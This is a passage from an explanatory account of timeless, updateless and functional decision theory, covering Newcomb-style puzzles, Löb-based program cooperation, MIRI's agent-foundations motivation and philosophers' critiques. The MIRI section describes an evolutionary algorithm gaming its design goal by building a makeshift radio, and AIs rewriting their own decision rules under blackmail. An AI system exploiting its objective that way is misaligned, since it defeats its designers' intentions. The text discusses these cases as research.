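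You can also use a causal graph to work out when two events should be independent. If neither event affects the other and you already know everything that causes either of them, you should learn nothing new about one by observing the other.

Yudkowsky found an exception. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to compute 678 × 987 simultaneously, too far apart for any signal to pass between them. You have inspected every transistor in both and know that they work. You haven't done the multiplication, but someone you trust tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give the two numbers even odds. Since you know the full physical state of both machines, the usual rule implies that their displays should be independent, with a 25% chance of showing 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune. But you know that this won't happen, and you wouldn't pay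 ten cents for a ticket that wins $100 if it does.

Here you are uncertain about a piece of arithmetic, which you could work out from what you already know. Yudkowsky called this uncertainty about computation, though the usual name is logical uncertainty. He handled it by adding a node to the graph for the unknown product, with an arrow to each display. When you see one display, you learn the product and can infer what the other display shows. He meant the node to stand for your ignorance, not for a number that exists somewhere and acts on the machines. This ignorance follows the same rules as ignorance about an ordinary common cause.

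### From calculators to choices

The next step is to treat a decision as the result of a calculation. Yudkowsky imagined Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy, runs the copy through the game, and fills or empties the opaque box according to what the copy does. At 8 a.m. Andy makes his real choice. Andy and the copy are like the two calculators, so the graph needs a node for the unknown result of Andy's reasoning, with arrows to both choices.

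A follower of CDT evaluates one-boxing by performing surgery on Andy's physical act at 8 a.m. and leaving the copy's act alone. She may therefore consider a case where Andy takes one box and the copy took two, although both reasoned the same way. Yudkowsky thought this was like imagining that 678 × 987 has one value in Mongolia and another on Neptune. He also complained that a follower of CDT who has watched a thousand games will infer the contents of the box from another player's choice, but will use a different graph when it is her own turn. She can reply that she uses the first graph to predict and the second to choose, and that these are different tasks.

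TDT performs the surgery on the new node instead. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* condenses the theory into one sentence, which begins: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". In the notation used earlier for EDT and CDT, the worth of an act is

T(A) = the sum, over all outcomes O, of P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe) × u(O),

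and the agent chooses the act for which T is highest. The expression "this computation yields A □→ O" means that if you set the node for the computation's result to A, outcome O follows. "Rest of universe" stands for what the agent knows about everything else, including the state in which the computation starts. "This computation" is the evaluation of the formula itself. The self-reference is legitimate, because a technique due to the logician Kurt Gödel allows a formula to refer to itself.

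A follower of TDT also imagines impossible things, because her reasoning has only one result and she could never have chosen the other options she considers. Yudkowsky's defence was that she doesn't yet know which options are impossible, whereas a follower of CDT knowingly imagines one computation giving two results. He made a similar point about the version of Newcomb's problem in which you get the million only if a number is prime. He agreed that you can't change whether a number is prime, but said that you can't change your own decision either, and that you determine it by going through the reasoning that produces it.

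### The theory at work

The three theories give different patterns of answers:

| | EDT | CDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Chewing gum | Avoid (without the tickle defence) | Chew | Chew |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Paying the driver who has already rescued you | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

In Newcomb's problem, setting the node to "one box" makes the copy choose one box too, so the box is full and Andy gets $1,000,000. Setting it to "both" leaves him with $1,000. If the predictor is 90% reliable, the arrow from Andy's reasoning to the prediction has a 10% chance of error. TDT then gives each option the same value as EDT does, because Andy's choice is linked to the box only through his reasoning.

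The chewing-gum case separates TDT from EDT. Yudkowsky asked how the correlation between gum and the gene could arise. If everyone followed CDT, everyone who read the research would chew, and chewing would not be evidence about their genes. He therefore supposed that people without the gene follow a simple form of EDT and avoid gum, while people with it use another procedure, which leads them to chew. The gene determines which procedure a person runs but does not affect that procedure's result. If a carrier now asks what would happen if her procedure recommended avoiding gum, she has to imagine every carrier avoiding it. Avoiding gum would no longer be a sign of good genes, and more carriers would die. TDT therefore recommends chewing.

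This result depends on how Yudkowsky drew the graph. A different story about how the gene influences people would require a different graph, and TDT has no general method for finding the right one. He acknowledged this in 2009, but noted that CDT also takes as given its claims about what would happen if you acted differently.

Suppose two copies of one program play the Prisoner's Dilemma for the numbers of lives in the earlier table. Setting their shared result to "cooperate" saves two billion people and setting it to "defect" saves one billion, so both cooperate. Yudkowsky listed mutual cooperation among the theory's results in the manuscript's abstract and described it as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality, but he never wrote the analysis he promised there. A follower of TDT doesn't cooperate out of kindness, and would defect against a machine that always cooperates, saving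 three billion people. Against the paperclip maximizer, her choice depends on whether the two reason alike, and the theory doesn't specify how similar their reasoning has to be.

### Gloria and the hitchhiker

The manuscript also makes a more general argument for a theory of this kind, about decision-determined problems, where the only thing about an agent that matters is its decisions. Yudkowsky imagined an agent named Gloria who understands exactly how such a problem works. She calculates what each type of decision-maker receives on average and decides as the type with the highest average does. No agent can systematically do better than her on these problems, because all agents who decide the same way face the same payoffs.

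A follower of CDT who could commit herself before the prediction would commit to doing what Gloria does. Gloria doesn't need to commit in advance, and she does just as well when she learns of the problem only after the predictor has left. She is therefore reflectively consistent on decision-determined problems. Yudkowsky intended TDT to agree with Gloria on those problems, to agree with CDT on problems where only past acts matter, and to cover other cases. He designed Gloria to win, so her success does not by itself prove that she is rational, and he was careful not to claim that it did.

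He did think that CDT has a defect that should worry even its supporters. Suppose that in 10% of games the predictor fills the box after the player chooses, based on that choice. A follower of CDT who doesn't know which kind of game she is in will one-box, because a 10% chance of causing a million-dollar payment is worth more than $1,000. The predictor foresees this, so she always gets the million. Now suppose that, before the predictor moves, a friend offers to tell her which kind of game it is. Nine times out of ten she would learn that the prediction comes first, take both boxes, and get $1,000. Her average would fall from $1,000,000 to $100,900, so she should be willing to pay up to $899,100 to stay ignorant.

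Yudkowsky uses Parfit's hitchhiker to answer the charge that these problems are artificial and unfair. In the philosopher Derek Parfit's story, your car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and you promise the only passing driver a reward if he takes you home. You can't lie convincingly, and you never do anything that will be worse for you. Once you are home, paying will be worse for you, so you won't pay. The driver sees this in your face and leaves you there. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and gas, and the reward is $100. The driver is as selfish as you are, and he has no wish to reward irrationality and only wants to know whether he will make money.

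A causal theorist might answer that keeping promises is rational because it protects your reputation. Yudkowsky agreed that this works when drivers look up your record, but it doesn't help when they judge you by your face. The reputation argument can also fail when everyone knows how many games there will be. In five rounds of Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT will take both boxes in the last round, and the predictor knows it. The follower then has no reason to one-box in the fourth round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, as it does with the paperclip maximizer.

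Real people are only partly transparent. Yudkowsky argued that any degree of transparency makes CDT's calculations slightly wrong, though a small error will seldom change the choice. He conceded that the real hitchhiker's problem is not purely decision-determined, because some people blush more easily than others, and some sincerely believe they will pay and then don't. The example shows that people treat us according to what they expect us to do. But a causal theorist can still give Rachel's answer, that wishing to be the type who pays is no reason to pay once you are home.

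### What the manuscript leaves unfinished

Yudkowsky put off formally stating his algorithm because he wanted to add steps related to Jeffrey's work on whether a choice still looks best once you have made it. He never gave the formal statement in the manuscript. He also gave no method for assigning probabilities to the results of unfinished calculations, and suggested asking a human mathematician for the time being. He knew of no formal way to compare the value of whole decision procedures, so his argument from reflective consistency can be made precise only one problem at a time.

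Imperfect predictors cause a deeper difficulty. A predictor does not have to copy Andy in full. It might find a shortcut through his reasoning, as Carl Friedrich Gauss did when, as a schoolboy, he summed the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. If the shortcut provably gives Andy's answer, one node can represent both calculations. For a shortcut that is only very reliable, Yudkowsky drew an arrow from Andy's reasoning to the prediction, with some chance of error. He called this "somewhat ad-hoc" and said that causal graphs are poorly suited to uncertainty about mathematics.

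The problem is worse when the other party is also reasoning about you. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* and its comments, Yudkowsky listed as unsolved the question of how to draw the graph when computations reason about one another without fully running one another. He also listed the question of which of two such agents "acts first" when each is waiting to see how the other's decision depends on its own.

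## Successor theories, agent foundations and their critics, 2009 to 2026

TDT, which Yudkowsky outlined in August 2009, could not handle "counterfactual mugging", a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov had posted on LessWrong on 19 March that year (LessWrong, *Counterfactual Mugging*).

### Paying for a coin that has already landed

Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. You learn this after the coin has landed tails.

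Followers of CDT and EDT both refuse. Paying gains them nothing, and since they already know how the coin fell, it isn't evidence of a gain either. Yet before the toss they would both have promised to pay, because a person who pays gains 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average. An older LessWrong wiki entry, *Counterfactual mugging*, describes TDT's answer as apparently undefined. TDT's formula takes as given what the agent knows about the rest of the universe. If that includes how the coin fell, the $10,000 drops out of the calculation.

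Paying is harder to justify in this puzzle than in Parfit's hitchhiker. A hitchhiker who pays the driver is alive because she is the type who pays, but someone who pays Omega gets nothing. The benefit goes only to the person she would have been if the coin had landed heads.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted in August 2009, LessWrong contributor Wei Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. It receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The world is a program that runs S somewhere inside it, and S may be unsure which program. For each possible output, S works out how all the programs it cares about would run if it gave that output on input X. It then returns the output with the highest expected value. S doesn't set a program's probability to zero even when its observations conflict with that program. Dai's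 proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT) because S doesn't update, or revise its probabilities in the light of evidence.

Suppose an AI starts the counterfactual mugging with $100. If S pays, the AI ends with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, the AI ends with $100 either way. Paying is better even if Omega is a poor predictor, as long as paying raises the chance that Omega expected payment by more than one percentage point.

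Dai showed that an agent that never updates can still respond to evidence. In his example, an AI draws balls from an urn of five red and five white balls, and earns points for accurately predicting each colour. The best rule for predicting from past draws is to give red a probability equal to its share of the remaining balls. An agent that picks this rule in advance gives red a probability of 50% at first and 44% after drawing one red ball, exactly as if it had updated. In a February 2010 revision, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, meaning an output for every possible input.

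Dai left two large gaps. Nobody knew how to handle logical uncertainty, so he assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that estimates what follows from each output. He also had to explain why you should care about what would have happened if a coin toss had gone the other way. He suggested, as a default, the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every mathematical structure physically exists, which would make the version of you who won the $10,000 as real as you are.

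### Games between reasoning agents

Dai also found a game in which it pays not to use TDT, and described it in the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Omega has two AIs that run TDT, and you submit a third. The AIs play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. They know what you submitted, but not which of the other two they are facing. The payoffs to each player are:

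| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| Defect | 6 | 1 |

If you submit an AI that runs CDT, each of Omega's AIs has a 50% chance of facing the other TDT player, which will make the same choice, and a 50% chance of facing yours, which will defect. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, and defecting has a payoff of 1, so each of Omega's AIs cooperates. Your AI therefore earns 6, whereas a TDT player would have earned 5 because everyone would have cooperated. A follower of TDT would therefore submit a CDT player. If she had to play in person and could rewrite herself, she would stop using TDT, so Dai concluded that TDT is not reflectively consistent.

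Yudkowsky replied that the game lies outside the class of problems TDT was built for, in which Omega responds directly to what you decide. Dai's TDT players respond to how your decision depends on theirs, so a CDT entrant and a TDT entrant get different payoffs for the same move. He also doubted that submitting a CDT player was a stable strategy. If it were so sensible, it would be odd for the other two AIs to run TDT. They could also adopt a policy of defecting whenever someone submits a CDT player, which would cut its payoff from 6 to 1. Whether that would work depends on who settles on a policy first, a problem he had already listed as unsolved. His reply preserves the claim of consistency only by excluding games between agents that reason about each other, such as the one with the paperclip maximizer.

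*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and others, solved one version of the game exactly. In this version, the players are programs that read each other's source code before a single round. A program can safely cooperate if it does so only with exact copies of itself, but it will defect against a copy with one trivial difference. It can't simply simulate its opponent either, because two such programs would simulate each other forever.

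Their program FairBot instead looks for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only truths, nobody can exploit it. It is less obvious what two FairBots will do, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, settles the question. It states that if a formal system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. The argument runs as follows:

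1. Let X be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If X is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate itself. The system can therefore prove "if X is provable, then X is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove X. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result. It also holds for FairBots written in different programming languages, and for practical versions that search only for proofs up to some sufficiently large length. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it would score higher by defecting. A second program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

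In 2008, commenters objected that a paperclip maximizer might reason quite differently from us. The programs that Barasz and colleagues studied can cooperate despite such differences, provided each can read the other's code and prove enough about it. Barasz and colleagues did not find a satisfactory sense in which any of these programs is the best possible player.

### Why MIRI treated this as a safety problem

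By 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) regarded decision theory as part of making advanced AI safe, and it belonged to what became known as agent foundations, research into the mathematical principles of reasoning and choice. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that good behaviour in tests is not enough to ensure safety, because a powerful system may meet situations its designers never imagined. In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillating circuit instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal account of what the best decision is, even if no computer could carry it out, before anyone built systems to approximate it.

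Yudkowsky had expected a two-boxing AI to repair its own decision rule, but the repair would cover only Newcomblike problems that begin after the rewrite. For example, an AI that follows causal decision theory and expects to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself will rewrite itself before the copying so that it cooperates, but has no causal reason to do so afterwards.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrated the danger of this gap with "retro blackmail". A researcher who can predict the AI perfectly has obtained its original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. The AI then gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it never pays. It should do so, since the researcher would foresee the rewrite from the original code and not release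 the virus. But an AI that follows CDT treats his prediction as independent of what it does now. If it is sure the virus is coming, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite, because paying the blackmailer costs it $50 million less than the virus would.

A designer cannot start with just any reasonable decision rule and rely on the AI to find the right one. This considerably weakens the 2008 prediction that a self-modifying AI would end up one-boxing.

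Soares and Fallenstein saw UDT as a better starting point. An agent that chooses its policy before observing anything is protected from ordinary blackmail. To resist retro blackmail, the agent must also reason about the output of its own computation, as TDT does, and Soares and Fallenstein had no fully satisfactory formal account of that reasoning.

### What functional decision theory changed

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) presented the successor to TDT to academic philosophers. Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and tells the agent to choose the output that would lead to the best outcome. This keeps TDT's main idea. The version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer also adopts UDT's practice of choosing policies, though the paper mostly discusses single acts for simplicity.

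The paper's new term is "subjunctive dependence". Two systems that compute the same function subjunctively depend on it, even if neither affects the other. Someone who writes down a calculator's answers also depends on the calculation, because she would write something else if the answer were different. But if two calculators both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other. When a follower of FDT imagines choosing differently, she changes everything that depends on her decision function and holds the rest fixed. This gives the same answers as TDT in Newcomb's problem and the chewing-gum case.

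A follower of FDT may even imagine having seen something different. Suppose a blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing the blackmailer and the victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim sends $1,000. The blackmailer starts the program only if he predicts that the victim will pay. Once the demand arrives, followers of CDT and EDT pay. A follower of FDT refuses, because if her function's output were "refuse", she would probably never have received the demand. If the blackmailer wrongly targets 0.09% of people who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the follower of FDT still refuses after receiving the demand. She would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%.

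Yudkowsky and Soares also raised an objection to CDT that doesn't rely on one-boxers ending up richer. Death, who predicts perfectly, will come for you tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, wherever he foresaw you would be. If you expect to stay in Damascus, CDT recommends fleeing to Aleppo, and if you expect to flee, it recommends staying. For $1, you can buy a truly random coin that Death cannot predict, and using it to choose a city would give you a 50% chance of survival. A follower of CDT declines, even though she fully believes she will die without the coin, because she evaluates her options as if Death's location were independent of her choice, and on that assumption she already has at least a 50% chance.

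The paper claims more broadly that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. Its authors knew of no counterexample, but had no formal definition of fairness. The informal description also covers a game that punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of a particular FDT follower. The payoffs depend only on behaviour, yet that follower always loses.

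### Burning to death for $100

In 2019 the philosopher Will MacAskill published *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong. In its best-known case, Bomb, you must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She left a note saying that she predicted this. You are the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

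FDT recommends the left box. If your function's output were "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it, so there would be no bomb and you would have saved $100. MacAskill thought that any plausible theory must respect a principle he called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that when you know exactly what each option will bring, you should choose the one that brings you the most. Here you know that the left box will kill you and the right box costs $100, so the principle requires taking the right box.

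Abram Demski, a defender of FDT, replied that you should judge a choice by the probabilities stated in the problem, as they stand before you see the boxes. Someone disposed to take the left box dies once in a trillion trillion cases, and someone disposed to take the right box nearly always loses $100. Unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶, the first disposition is the better bet. Demski compared someone who sees the bomb and complains to a gambler who has just lost at overwhelmingly favourable odds. But unlike the gambler, who has already lost, that person can still avoid the bomb by taking the right box.

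Another commenter pointed out that the case doesn't specify what the predictor's simulation of you saw. If the simulation saw an empty left box, UDT lets you take the left box when it is empty and the right box when you see a bomb. If the simulation saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. UDT then requires you to care about the real person as much as yourself. That may suit an AI, whose designers can choose its goals, but many humans would rather save the person looking at the bomb.

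MacAskill also suggested that evaluating both acts and characters by their causal consequences would keep much of what attracts people to FDT. Defecting may then be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though it is best to be someone who cooperates. Demski answered that the best procedure ought to lead to the best acts, and that CDT's recommendation to abandon CDT counts against it. The same disagreement divided Yudkowsky from Joyce over Rachel's envy, and nobody has found a neutral premise that settles it.

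### When is it the same computation?

Another objection is that FDT may not give definite answers. MacAskill imagined a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two machines compute the same thing if the foreigners read the sign the opposite way from us, but different things if they read it as we do. He thought no further fact could settle whether the computations are the same, so whether a predictor is running your algorithm, and hence whether you should one-box, would depend on an arbitrary interpretation. Demski accepted that this was a serious challenge, but thought we need facts about what a system computes anyway, for example to say whether it is suffering.

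A predictor might also succeed without running anything like your algorithm. Suppose Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and the predictor looks only at where you come from. FDT seems to treat this as a mere correlation and recommend two-boxing. MacAskill thought this undermined the theory's motivation, since the original case for one-boxing did not depend on how Omega makes its predictions. Demski agreed that existing versions of FDT two-box too often, but doubted that one-boxing is right when the prediction is so crude.

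The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz had raised a deeper problem in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), based on his report for a philosophy journal on the FDT paper. He had recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. FDT requires an agent to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from such a false statement. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, supposing that it recommends two-boxing would imply that the opaque box is empty, that it is full, and that it contains a round square. Schwarz also argued that an agent who supposes this while remaining certain of basic arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities.

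Yudkowsky and Soares had called the missing account of such reasoning FDT's "main drawback", but considered it a technical gap. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from an unproved conjecture, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. This shows that people can reason under logical uncertainty, but it doesn't show which facts an agent should hold fixed when she imagines a different output. By 2019, researchers could use a method called logical induction to assign probabilities to unproved statements, but according to Demski it had so far yielded only something closer to EDT. He argued that CDT faces the same difficulty, because in a universe that follows mathematical laws, imagining a different act also means imagining an impossibility.

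Schwarz suggested avoiding mathematical impossibilities by having the agent suppose only that she is the kind of person who makes a certain choice. He also showed that FDT can take into account more than the agent's own character, with odd results. Suppose you know that having children would make you miserable, but your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, you would probably not exist. You prefer a miserable existence to none, so FDT recommends having children, and you end up worse off than a follower of CDT. Schwarz added that an engineer who wants an agent that resists blackmail could keep CDT and give the agent enough pride to prefer revenge to paying.

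### The argument in 2026

The dispute flared up again on LessWrong in the summer of 2026. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a post sympathetic to FDT, complained that both sides were avoiding the real disagreement. Almost everyone accepts that you should become a person who refuses blackmail if you have time to do so. The theories differ over someone who has never considered the question and is already facing a demand, such as an AI that is blackmailed the moment it starts running. The post describes three ways to make sense of refusing:

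- Other versions of reality exist, and your refusal protects you there.
- Your refusal changes the past, or makes your present situation impossible.
- You might be the abstract computation itself, before anything has settled whether the blackmail happens.

All three are claims about what exists, and most people would not accept them without argument. The 2017 paper had presented FDT as neutral on such questions. If the post is right, the money agents win cannot justify FDT by itself, because the person holding the blackmail letter can reasonably ask how refusing helps her. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, which summarizes the post's series, adds that ordinary reasons for making and keeping commitments can support the practical recommendations, and argues that the metaphysics is true.

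Dai replied that he had stated his metaphysical assumptions openly in 2009, and added that they help less with logical uncertainty. If a coin toss decides whether Omega pays, you can believe in a world where the coin landed the other way. But if a digit of pi decides it, a world with a different digit is impossible, so it makes little sense to say that such a world exists.

Some of FDT's supporters also consider it unfinished. In the discussion around *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct* (2026), one participant understood MIRI to be confident only in the broader family of theories based on logical dependence, with FDT as one version that has known flaws. The same participant thought that telling Anthropic's AI model Claude to follow FDT exactly would probably be "dangerously suboptimal", and preferred to explain what a good decision theory should achieve.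 Dai thought FDT owed its prominence over UDT more to publication and Yudkowsky's preference than to better arguments. He wrote that he had once expected fairly rapid progress in the field, but that it was now "significantly stalled".
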